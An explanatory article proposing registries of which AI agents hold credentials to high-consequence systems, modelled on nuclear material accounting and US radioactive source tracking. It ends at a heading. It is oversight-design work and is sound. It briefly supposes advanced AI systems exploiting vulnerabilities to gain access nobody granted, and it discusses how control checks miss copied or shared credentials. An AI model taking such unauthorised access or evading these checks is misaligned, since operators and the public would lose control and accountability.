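# Tool access registries for AI agents: recording which agents can operate high-consequence systems

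## What a tool access registry is and what it would record

A tool access registry is a proposed official record of which AI agents can operate systems where a wrong action could do grave harm, such as grid controls, payment systems or synthetic DNA ordering. It would also name the person or organisation accountable for each connection. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. As of late 2026, no government, company or standards body appears to run one of these registries, though several keep records that overlap with the proposal.

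The case for a tool access registry is that people now use AI to take actions as well as to get advice. A chatbot's bad advice causes harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent with access to a control system may send a mistaken command before anyone reads it. The people who run that system then need to know what kind of agent sent the command, who deployed it and whom to call.

### How an agent reaches an outside system

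Most agents are built around a general-purpose AI model, which by itself only produces output such as text. Developers usually wrap the model in ordinary software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this design in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. A tool is a function outside the model that an agent can call, such as a database query, a payment or a machine command.

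Suppose a contractor sets up an agent to manage a water utility's pumps. The scaffolding gives the model its instructions, the latest sensor readings and a list of available tools, with the inputs each tool accepts. To slow a pump, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool ("set pump speed") and fills in the inputs (pump 3, 55 per cent). The scaffolding then attaches a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that the utility's system accepts as proof that the agent may connect, and sends the command over the network. The command arrives at an interface, the point where outside software can reach the control system. The control system checks the credential and changes the pump's speed. The scaffolding returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

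The Model Context Protocol is an open-source standard and a common way to connect tools to AI applications. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a design in which a developer exposes data or tools through a server, and an AI application connects to it as a client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, a fourfold increase that year.

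Engineers at the utility see only the last part of this chain, a valid credential and a well-formed command. From those alone, they may be unable to tell which model chose the command, whether a person approved it, or which company is responsible for it. A shared protocol does not solve this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

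### Which interfaces count as high-consequence

The proposed registry covers only high-consequence interfaces, which are access points where commands can cause severe or irreversible harm. Registering every tool that every agent can call would be unmanageable, and most entries would be for routine tools such as calendars and web search. The interface owner is the organisation that runs the system behind such an interface and decides who may connect to it.

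Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people might lose control of advanced AI systems, offers useful vocabulary for deciding what a registry should cover. It focuses on three factors outside the model that people can change today: deployment context, affordances and permissions. It sets aside the model's capabilities because researchers do not agree on which ones are dangerous or at what level.

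A deployment context is an AI system's intended use together with its environment. A system that transcribes archive documents for the military and one that is part of a military targeting system share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes when people can reasonably expect a malfunction there to have severe effects, and when complexity or lack of time makes the failure likely to cascade. Their initial list contains critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The evidence for this list is modest. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios, of which two take place in critical infrastructure and two in the military. Governments also disagree about which sectors are critical. For example, the EU's cybersecurity directive covers space and public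 administration, while the American list includes dams and the defence industrial base.

An agent's affordances are the resources and opportunities its environment gives it to affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. Its permissions are its authorisations to use them. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a social media site, where a system may have the technical access to read posts but no permission to publish, or permission to publish but no way to reach the site. Suppose a water utility's contract forbids its maintenance agent to touch the chemical dosing controls, but the agent's account on the control network can reach them. An auditor who checked only the permissions would miss this dangerous access.

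Apollo's framework classifies deployments, whereas a registry has to classify points of access, so the framework does not fit exactly. An agent whose only task is to draft a weekly report on pump performance has a harmless use, but if its credential also lets it change pump speeds, the interface is still high-consequence. A registry should classify interfaces by what commands sent through them could do, whatever the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) intends.

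The NIST workshop produced finer questions for applying that rule. They ask whether the tool can only read, can write within limits, or can write freely, and whether its effects last and anyone can reverse them. On these tests, a command that changes the chlorine dose meets the definition, while a read-only feed of pressure readings does not, even though an intruder might find it informative.

Stix and colleagues want deployers to restrict access to what the task strictly requires, and they would rule out some deployments altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. Their framework does not include registration, but it does call for a fresh assessment at specified intervals and whenever the risk changes, which requires a list of the access agents already have.

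### A connection record

The basic entry in a tool access registry is the connection record, which links an agent, its principal, an interface and the permissions the interface owner has granted. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that is responsible for it. In the invented example below, a water utility hires a contractor to maintain its pumps, and the contractor's agent has write access to the utility's controls.

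| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | HPS-PUMP-0417 |
| Model and version | Example Model, version 4.2 |
| Deployer | Tarn Automation, the subcontractor that runs the agent day to day |
| Principal | Harrow Pump Services, the maintenance contractor |
| Interface | Pump controls, Eastfield works, Alder Valley Water |
| Permissions | Read all pump sensors; set pumps 1 to 4 between 40% and 70% of full speed, from 22:00 to 05:00; no access to chemical dosing |
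| Approver | Head of control systems, Alder Valley Water |
| Start date | 2 November 2026 |
| Expiry date | 30 April 2027 |
| Emergency contact | Harrow duty engineer, 24-hour telephone line |

The identifier is for this deployment, not the product, because Tarn Automation may run the same agent at twenty utilities. The deployer and principal will often be the same company, but they differ here because a subcontractor does the daily work. The principal has a separate line so that the utility knows which of the two firms to call.

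The permissions line is the hardest to write well. "Write access" would be too vague to check. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, offer a more exact form. For each capability, an operator specifies which tools the agent can call, on which resources, within what range of values, during which hours, and whether a human must approve. They would keep these details in a "tool and capability registry". Despite the similar name, this is a component inside the software that runs an organisation's agents, and it supports a check on every tool call when it is made. A tool access registry would describe the same limits where people outside that organisation could consult them. An entry there would not stop a bad command, so the utility would still need its own controls to do that.

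An entry can also go out of date. If Tarn Automation moves the agent to version 5 of the model in January without reporting it, the record is wrong from that day. Blycha and colleagues, writing about military systems, treat this as a separate risk, because after an update the system in use is no longer the one reviewers examined. The expiry date limits how long such an error can last, but only if the credential expires on the same day.

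### Records that resemble it

Other records of AI systems already exist or have been proposed, and some are also called registries. They differ in what each entry covers and in what readers can learn from them.

| Record | One entry for each | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access registry | Connection between an agent and a high-consequence interface | Which agents can operate this system now, and who answers for them? |
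| Model registry | AI model | Which powerful models exist, and who built them, and how? |
| Public index of agent products | Agent product | Which agents are available, and what have their developers disclosed? |
| Activity log | Action | What did this agent do, and when? |
| Incident database | Disclosed failure or weakness | What has gone wrong before? |

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that national governments require developers to register frontier models, the most capable ones, before public deployment. Each entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general architecture, its security, and the results of the developer's own tests. Developers would confirm or update entries twice a year and face fines in proportion to their turnover if they failed to comply. The registry would help governments monitor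 the technology, enforce rules on particular models, write new rules and build expertise. The proposal's summary list of fields does not include the outside systems that a model can operate, and one model might have thousands of these connections. McKernon and colleagues also wanted businesses to verify a frontier model's registration before using it, and a connection record in a tool access registry could cite that registration in its model field.

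The best-known index of agent products is the AI Agent Index. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes its first edition, for which Kolt and colleagues at several universities compiled 33 fields of information on 67 agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. Fewer than 20 per cent of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 per cent reported an external safety evaluation. A manager at Alder Valley Water could use an index like this to choose a product, but it would not show whether a copy of that product was already running on the utility's network.

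An activity log records what an agent does with its access. Sharma and Shah want operators to be able to reconstruct what an agent observed, which action it proposed, what the policy check decided, which tool ran and what happened. A log that supports this holds far more detail than a connection record, but it starts only with the agent's first action. An agent that has held write access for six months without using it may leave no sign of that access in the log, and an interface owner would want to find unused access before something goes wrong.

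Incident databases begin even later, after an event has been reported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers failures, attacks and security tests that involve agents. It combines multiple reports of the same event into one record, which shows whether the agent acted, was the target, produced output that a person acted on, or misbehaved only when testers provoked it. The database does not include connections that have never caused trouble.

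### The purposes of a registry

The arguments for a tool access registry are that it would help trace an action to a responsible party, warn interface owners when a model proves faulty, and show how much critical systems depend on one model.

Tracing is the simplest. Suppose pump 3 at Eastfield burns out at night, and the utility's log records the credential used for the last command. If that credential carries the agent's identifier, the night staff can go from the log to the connection record and from there to Harrow's duty engineer. Otherwise they have to work out from contracts and network accounts whose software it was. Kolt lists attributing actions to particular agents among the core functions researchers want from agent infrastructure. Blycha and colleagues compare registration to the registers of companies, vehicles and ships, which do not prevent every harm but ensure that an identified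 legal person is answerable for what happens.

That person may not be the one who is ultimately liable. Kolt lists the division of liability among users, developers and intermediaries as an unsettled question, and recording a name in a register does not settle it. If someone used a stolen Tarn Automation credential, investigators would also start with the wrong company.

A registry would help with warnings because copies of a model share its faults. Stix and colleagues describe how users of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, found that certain rare strings of characters produced bizarre answers. When asked what one such string referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". This was a curiosity in a chatbot, but a comparable fault could turn up in a model that operates pumps. The developer could alert its direct customers, but it might not know which of them had built the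 model into an agent, or where those agents were in use. A registry operator, the body that keeps the registry and controls who may query it, could search the model field and notify every interface owner on the resulting list. McKernon and colleagues point to a similar system in medicine, the US database of unique device identifiers, which exists so that the authorities can track medical devices throughout their working lives. The search depends on accurate version numbers in the records, which is why the silent update in January matters so much.

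No single utility can measure how much the sector depends on one model. Suppose 180 of 300 water utilities use agents from different contractors that all run on the same model. Each utility sees only its own contract, but a fault or outage in that model would reach all 180 at once. Stix and colleagues ask deployers to assess the potential for failures to cascade across interconnected systems, which a deployer cannot do thoroughly without seeing other firms' connections. A regulator with the registry's records could count those connections.

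This last purpose requires by far the most complete data. One accurate record is enough to trace one action, but a count of dependence misleads if many connections are missing. The missing ones are also unlikely to be typical, since a deployer who neglects to register an agent may well be careless about other things. Connections that exist but do not appear in the registry are called a coverage gap. Blycha and colleagues accept the same limit for their own scheme, whose benefit rises with the proportion of agents on the register. Part of the gap may remain under any reporting duty. Stix and colleagues expect that advanced systems might one day exploit vulnerabilities to gain access that nobody gave them, and nobody would file a record of that. A complete registry would also create a security risk, because a list of which agents can operate which pumps, payment systems and laboratories would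 be valuable to an attacker.

### Where the idea comes from

No single paper or law appears to have founded the idea. McKernon and colleagues worked out one part, what a government might record about a model, and Sharma and Shah worked out another, how an operator might describe an agent's permissions. Blycha and colleagues come closest to a complete design. They would register every agent that acts in "consequential activity" and link it to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. They also survey other plans for registering agents, as well as the EU's database of high-risk AI systems, whose entries record a system and its provider.

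These schemes begin with the agent or the product, whereas a tool access registry would begin with the dangerous system and require its owner to account for every agent that can operate it. Nobody seems to have fully specified such a registry, with its fields, duties and checks, and there has been no trial of one. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions even for their own broader design.

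The approach behind the proposal comes from nuclear material accounting, in which holders of uranium and plutonium keep records of what they have and inspectors check the records against the material. Writers on AI have already applied ideas from nuclear controls to hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that advanced chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, take a great deal of capital to produce, can be counted, and come from a small number of suppliers. Most of this is not true of a connection between an agent and a pump. A contractor can create one in minutes and copy it at almost no cost, and it contains no physical material for an inspector to measure.

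## Nuclear material accounting, the model for the proposal

Nuclear material accounting means establishing how much uranium, plutonium and thorium a site holds and explaining every change in those amounts. Internationally, its purpose is to reveal whether a country has taken material out of civilian use to make weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept outside checks on all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, carries out those checks.

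The IAEA (2022) describes three levels of nuclear material accounting in its *Safeguards Glossary*. Each plant's operator measures the material and keeps the accounts. A national or regional authority oversees the operators and sends reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors independently verify the figures.

### Areas, measurements and reports

Before nuclear material arrives at a new plant, the country gives the IAEA details of the design, including the layout and the routes the material will take. The IAEA uses these details to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones for which the operator can determine how much material crosses the boundary and how much is inside. The operator measures both at key measurement points, which include the inputs, outputs and stores of each area.

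A fuel factory might have one area for uranium powder and another for finished fuel assemblies, because the two need different accounting methods. Assemblies are in item form, meaning each is a separate unit with its own identity, so an inspector can count them. Powders, liquids and gases are in bulk form, so the operator has to weigh and sample them, and these measurements are never exact.

Between stocktakes, the operator keeps a running total called the book inventory. It starts from the last measured stock and changes with every recorded increase or decrease. Increases include deliveries and plutonium that a reactor produces. Decreases include shipments, measured waste, radioactive decay, accidental loss and theft.

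The United States keeps its national accounts of nuclear material in a database called the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, manages the system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear sites, co-sponsors it. The records run from the 1940s to the present.

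Under the NRC's rule for licensees, *Nuclear material transaction reports*, the sender and recipient must both report any transfer of at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. The sender must file by the close of the next working day, and the recipient within ten days of the material's arrival. A company that imports material must fill in both the sender's and recipient's parts of the form and run its own tests of the weight and enrichment.

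Double reporting makes omissions and errors easier to find. If one company forgets to file, the other's report has no matching report. If both file but their figures differ, the accounts show a shipper/receiver difference. In the IAEA's example, the sender lists a drum of uranium oxide at 100 kg and the recipient measures 95 kg, which leaves 5 kg to explain. The method fails if both companies agree not to report a transfer.

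Running the database takes a lot of human work. Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, in *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, report that NMMSS processes more than half a million records and produces nearly ten thousand reports a year. Software catches formatting and coding errors, and analysts contact the site to resolve the rest. From time to time, they also reconcile each site's records with its physical inventory. Some government sites still submit electronic versions of the old paper forms, which analysts may have to retype. Rubenstone and colleagues put trained staff and open communication with the sites first among their lessons from the system.

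### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, typically a year, the operator takes a physical inventory. Staff list, count and measure everything in the area, and compare the result with the book inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for. In its simplest form, the equation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. The books show 105 kg, but staff measure 104.2 kg at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for is 100 + 40 − 35 − 104.2 = 0.8 kg. A real balance would also include other increases and decreases, such as production and decay.

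Whether a difference of 0.8 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. In an area that contains only items, the IAEA says the difference should be zero, and anything else points to a problem to investigate. In a bulk area, the IAEA expects some difference, and accountants compare it with the combined uncertainty of all the measurements. For plants that make plutonium fuel, the IAEA's expected uncertainty is 0.5 per cent, or roughly 0.5 kg on a stock of 105 kg, so ordinary measurement error could produce a difference of 0.8 kg. The difference can also be negative, when staff find more material than the books show.

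### What measurement error can hide

The IAEA judges losses against a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in making the explosive. The missing 0.8 kg of plutonium is a tenth of a significant quantity.

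At a large plant, the same percentage uncertainties can hide much more missing material. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, is 1 per cent. For a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors could reliably detect only an even larger loss. The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error, so many differences will exceed it even when no material is missing. If errors follow a bell curve and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a loss would have to reach about 260 kg for them to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

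Operators can reduce the margin of error by closing the balance more often. In one month the imaginary plant would handle about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. Some large plants can go further with near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed stock figures continuously available to the IAEA. But a thief could still take 1 kg each month, well within the monthly error, and have 12 kg by the end of the year. Inspectors can look for this pattern by adding up the differences from successive periods, although errors from a badly calibrated scale would also accumulate.

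### Inspection and undeclared material

IAEA inspectors compare an operator's accounts with its operating records and with the reports the country has filed. They then count items, weigh containers and take samples. Seals and cameras help them confirm that nobody has moved material since their last visit. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

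Inspectors have to assume that someone may be trying to deceive them. An operator could overstate shipments, understate deliveries, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site until the inspection is over. A balanced account does not rule these out, so the IAEA takes its own measurements.

A good balance also reveals nothing about a plant that the country never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that the IAEA distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and that it is complete. Checking completeness became prominent in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some countries that already had full inspection agreements. The IAEA responded with stronger measures, including a 1997 model protocol that gave it additional legal authority. For a tool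 access registry, the equivalent of an undeclared plant is the coverage gap.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA's monitoring with uncovering undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. The North Korean discrepancies led to the country's withdrawal from the treaty and to international sanctions, but not to an agreed account of the material. Although the accounting exposed the problem, it could not compel the country to open its sites or explain the difference.

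When inspectors lose access, they can also lose track of material that was previously accounted for. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but that November the IAEA (2025) told its board that the status of Iran's enriched uranium stocks still needed urgent attention. The agency normally aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as the IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran in July.

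Exemptions leave a less obvious gap. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries that year and reached conclusions for 175. The other 15 had an old form of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little nuclear material. The IAEA says it can no longer draw conclusions about such countries because its verification work there is limited. A registry that exempted small water utilities could have the same gap, even if each exemption looked reasonable.

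### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the organisation of nuclear accounting would suit a tool access registry. At Alder Valley Water, the invented utility whose contractor's agent controls its pumps, the pump-control interface is the boundary and the utility is the custodian. When the utility grants access to an agent, it would file a connection record, and the deployer, Tarn Automation, would file its own. The registry operator would look for grants that only one of them had reported. At regular intervals the utility would compare the records with what its control system accepts, and an outside inspector would repeat some of the checks.

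A registry could also borrow the IAEA's treatment of trade secrets. A country can ask the IAEA to draw a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that accounting concentrates on what crosses the boundary. Similarly, Tarn Automation might keep its agent's instructions private while the utility records exactly which commands the agent can send.

A registry would also need a way to get people to take part. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, describes nuclear safeguards as an exchange in which countries accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. An interface owner could offer deployers a simpler exchange by issuing credentials only to those that have registered. This would not work on owners who wanted to avoid the registry themselves, so their duty to take part would have to come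 from law or a regulator's licence conditions.

Outside inspection might take the longest to establish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control agreements, and those reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. Satellites cannot detect credentials, so a registry has no such substitute. However, a national regulator that already has the power to inspect water utilities would not have to negotiate a treaty first.

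### Where the analogy fails

Critics of the nuclear model object that AI offers nothing comparable to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the IAEA's authority depends on physical evidence, since inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material. AI capabilities have no equivalent, and a body that copied the IAEA's structure without such evidence would lack its means of establishing facts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point. In arms control, trained experts can validate measurements against objective standards, but methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce results that all experts would accept.

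These objections are persuasive about capabilities, such as whether a model could design a weapon, but less so about a record of access. A technician can test whether the pump controls accept a particular credential without understanding the model. The result is still weaker evidence than weighing nuclear material, because it comes from software that the utility administers and that an intruder might have altered. An inspector would need to test the controls directly rather than accept a printed list.

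Conservation of matter is the harder problem. Plutonium does not appear or disappear without a physical cause. A country's total changes as reactors produce plutonium and some of its isotopes decay, but operators can calculate both effects. They estimate a reactor's production from the power it generates, and they know that half of any stock of plutonium-241 decays in about 14 years.

Nothing similar limits the number of agents. Tarn Automation could make fifty copies of its pump agent in seconds, give each different instructions and delete them all before an inspector arrived. It could write a balance of agents created and deleted, but the company would supply every figure, and inspectors could not check them against a physical measurement. Copying also makes it unclear what an agent's identifier should refer to.

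Speed weakens the analogy further. The IAEA estimates that making finished weapon components takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and 1 to 3 months from spent fuel. Inspectors can plan their visits around such delays. An agent with a valid credential could send a damaging command within seconds of receiving it, so even a daily check might come too late. Regular checks would still help the utility find access that somebody had left open but nobody had yet misused.

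Access also has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate a small unexplained difference because a bomb requires a substantial amount of material. At a high-consequence interface, one unexplained credential could be enough to cause the harm the registry is meant to prevent.

### Counting credentials instead of agents

The most promising fix is to count the credentials that give agents access, rather than the agents themselves. The interface owner controls who receives credentials, and copying an agent does not add one to the owner's records. The resulting balance is adapted from the IAEA's equation. No published proposal appears to set it out, and nobody seems to have tried it.

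Suppose Alder Valley Water starts the month with 40 agent credentials. It issues 12 more, revokes 5, and 3 expire. Its records should then show 40 + 12 − 5 − 3 = 44. If the control system accepts 47 credentials, three are unexplained.

| Part of the balance | Plutonium example | Credential example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 40 |
| Increases | 40 kg received | 12 issued |
| Decreases | 35 kg shipped | 5 revoked, 3 expired |
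| Total on the books | 105 kg | 44 |
| Total found by checking | 104.2 kg | 47 |
| Difference | 0.8 kg too little | 3 too many |

Credentials resemble fuel assemblies more than powder because each one can be identified and counted individually, without weighing. Under the IAEA's rule for items, the difference between the records and the count should be zero. This is an advantage over plutonium, because the utility could not dismiss the three extra credentials as measurement error. They might have innocent causes, such as a test account that an engineer forgot to close or a revocation that never reached the backup server, but an intruder might also have created them.

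The utility should match individual credentials as well as totals. If a fault makes the system reject two of the 44 recorded credentials and accept five that nobody recorded, the total is again 47 and the difference is again three, but the utility has seven problems to investigate.

Finding the true total may be difficult. If the controls use passwords or keys, the system usually stores a list of them or of their accounts. If they use signed certificates, the system may accept any certificate with a valid signature and keep no list. The utility would then have to reconcile the signer's records with the logs of certificates that agents have used. A forged certificate that nobody had yet used would appear in neither.

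The balance's largest weakness is theft, because a thief can copy a credential and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the store. Alder Valley's books would show 44 credentials and its system would accept 44, even while an intruder was using one of them. Sharing causes a similar error. If Tarn Automation runs twenty agents on one credential, the utility will count one. The count of agent credentials will also miss any agent that works through an engineer's personal login or sends its commands through another program that has its own access.

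The utility would also miss changes in permissions if it only counted credentials. If somebody extended an existing credential from reading the sensors to setting the chlorine dose, the total would stay at 44. Nuclear accountants face a similar problem with uranium, which becomes more dangerous as its enrichment rises even if its weight stays the same. For enriched uranium, they record the total weight and the weight of the fissile isotopes separately. A registry could likewise reconcile each credential's permissions as well as the number of credentials.

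When nuclear inspectors cannot resolve an ambiguous finding, they may have to re-establish the whole physical inventory, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes is slow and costly. A utility could do the equivalent by revoking every agent credential and issuing new ones to the deployers it can identify. This would also shut out anyone using a stolen credential until they stole a new one. However, it would interrupt all 44 authorised connections, possibly while the pumps depended on them.

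A rival approach would keep the agents in the accounts but change what accountants record about them. A post on the Fission Stack blog, *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, responds to a US project in which an AI system produced 208 pages of reactor licensing material in a day, work that would typically take a human team four to six weeks. The project planned to have an AI agent review such documents before submission, and the post questions how outsiders could know that these systems were as limited as they appeared.

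The post proposes tracking each system's persistent identity, its current capabilities (including its memory and tool access) and its descent from earlier systems. The accounts would record when a system is created, splits in two, merges with another or is retired. If logging failed, trust in the system would drop automatically and stay lower until an independent check restored it. This rule borrows from nuclear practice, where the post says a break in the chain of knowledge can halt operations until staff reconcile the material balance.

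Such records would cover some changes that a credential balance misses, including a new model behind an old credential. But they depend on the deployer reporting every copy, or on technical controls that prevent unrecorded copying. According to the post, no institution has made the framework a standard. A utility can count its own credentials without waiting for reports, controls or a standard, and could still ask deployers for each agent's history as an additional condition of access.

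### Checks beyond the balance

Research on AI verification has mostly considered how governments could check one another's development of powerful models, rather than how a utility could check its connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the IAEA's combination of methods a vital role model for monitoring computing power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. For a registry, the useful access would be permission for an inspector to test the control system directly.

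The most detailed comparison comes from Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. She examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looked for AI equivalents in model development and computing hardware. She assessed their technical, institutional and political feasibility, and how soon anyone could introduce them. Her paper discusses three in detail:

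- A public database of open-source information, such as news reports, patents and company announcements, rates high because researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers.
- Voluntary reporting by developers rates medium, since some already publish information about their models but could decide to stop.
- A complete inventory of the hardware in a data centre rates low, because it would require a central authority with the power to demand one.

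These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and they should not transfer unchanged to a registry. The inventory scores poorly because there is no international body. But a national water regulator might already have the authority to require a list of credentials from every utility, which would make an inventory one of the easier tools to adopt. Voluntary reporting looks less promising, because careless deployers are unlikely to volunteer.

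More broadly, Krawec recommends comparing overlapping sources of information, as the IAEA does with countries' declarations, its own inspections and open sources. This would help where the credential balance is weakest. Access logs might show one credential in use from two cities at once, which could indicate sharing or theft. Open sources could reveal agents missing from the registry. If a contractor's website advertised an agent at Alder Valley Water that wasn't in the registry, the registry operator would have a reason to call the utility.

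## Tracking radioactive sources and registering chemical sites in the United States

Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive sources, which are small amounts of radioactive material sealed in metal capsules. Most are no larger than a fingernail. Doctors use them to treat cancer, and engineers use them to find flaws in welds. Authorities worry that terrorists could use them in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

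The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, records the most dangerous radioactive sources in its National Source Tracking System. This register is more like a tool access registry than the uranium and plutonium accounts are, because each entry is for one object with a serial number and a named holder.

### What the tracking system records

The IAEA sorts radioactive material into five categories by danger, and the NRC tracks the top two. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) reports about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities in the United States. The NRC shares oversight of this material with 40 "agreement states", which license most users within their borders.

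| Category | Amount, as a multiple of the smallest that can cause permanent injury | Tracked individually? | Must the seller check the buyer's licence with the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Yes | Yes, including the delivery address |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | No | No, a copy of the licence can be enough |

In the founding rule, the NRC (2006) required licence holders to start reporting in November 2007, but the system did not start operating until January 2009. The current rule, eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, requires a company to report by the close of the next business day after it makes, transfers, receives, takes apart or disposes of a tracked source. Sender and recipient both report a transfer, as they do for plutonium. The sender also gives an estimated arrival date, so the NRC can tell when a receipt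 is overdue, but the system does not track the shipment in transit.

The paperwork takes little time. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Form for Tracking Radioactive Materials Safely* gives the NRC's estimate as 17,825 responses a year from 977 organisations, taking 2,181 hours in total, or about seven minutes per response.

Every January, each company compares the sources it holds with its entries in the system and files reports to resolve any differences. By 31 January it must confirm the data are correct. If it discovers a mistake at any other time, it has five business days to fix it.

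Holders of category 2 material must also verify every week that it is still there. In April 2026 the NRC proposed to end this check, arguing that workers handle many of these sources every day and would soon notice a loss. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's (2026) timeline of NRC rules lists the final version for 31 March 2027. The NRC's argument would not work for AI agents, because unused credentials are the most likely to escape notice.

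The same proposal would end the requirement to reinvestigate people every ten years if they have unescorted access to the material. The NRC says that no company has withdrawn anyone's access because of a reinvestigation since the requirement took effect in 2013. This is some evidence that repeat checks on people find little, but it may not apply to agents, because a deployer can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

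### Checking a licence before a sale

Tracking reports arrive after a source has moved, so they cannot stop a sale to the wrong buyer. The NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller to confirm before the transfer that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material. The seller can ask the authority that issued the licence or use the NRC's online License Verification System. If the online system is down and the seller cannot reach the authority in an emergency, the seller may accept the buyer's written certification but must confirm it by the end of the next business day.

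The verification system draws on the tracking records and a database of licences. A buyer with a genuine licence can still be ineligible, because the licence limits the total amount the buyer may hold. If a hospital is licensed to hold up to ten units of a material and already has nine, it cannot lawfully buy two more, but the licence alone would not show this. NRC officials consider full automation impractical because licences are complex, so a person must still do some checks.

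This is manageable at the current volume. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* counts about 11,000 transfers of category 1 and 2 material a year, or roughly 30 a day.

### How investigators got around the threshold

Under a weaker rule for category 3 material, sellers can accept a copy of the buyer's licence without contacting the regulator, and the tracking system does not record the sale. A buyer could therefore collect several category 3 sources that together amount to a category 2 quantity.

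The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested this weakness repeatedly. In 2007 its investigators set up a shell company, obtained a real licence, altered it and got sellers to commit to supplying a dangerous quantity of material.

For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators created three fictitious companies and rented empty premises for each. They applied for licences to hold a category 3 source just below the category 2 threshold. Officials visited all three sites and refused two applications after asking probing questions. At the third, an official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got its licence. The investigators then altered the licence and secured commitments for enough sources to reach category 2. White (2016), a senior health physicist at the NRC, stressed in the agency's reply that only one of the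 three attempts had worked.

In the next investigation, investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that they sent the forgeries to two American vendors, and both shipped a category 3 source. The investigators refused the deliveries, so the material went back. A foreign vendor, however, checked the licence with the state authority, which recognised the forgery, and the FBI became involved. No American rule required this vendor to check, and GAO points out that doing so was against its financial interest.

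The investigators made only a few attempts, so these tests cannot show how often criminals exploit the gap. They also did not try to buy category 1 or 2 material in 2022, so their success is little evidence of how well the stricter check works. However, the tests showed that the tracking system did not protect against these purchases. The NRC acknowledged that the system would not have detected them, because it does not cover category 3 sources.

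### Why the gap remains

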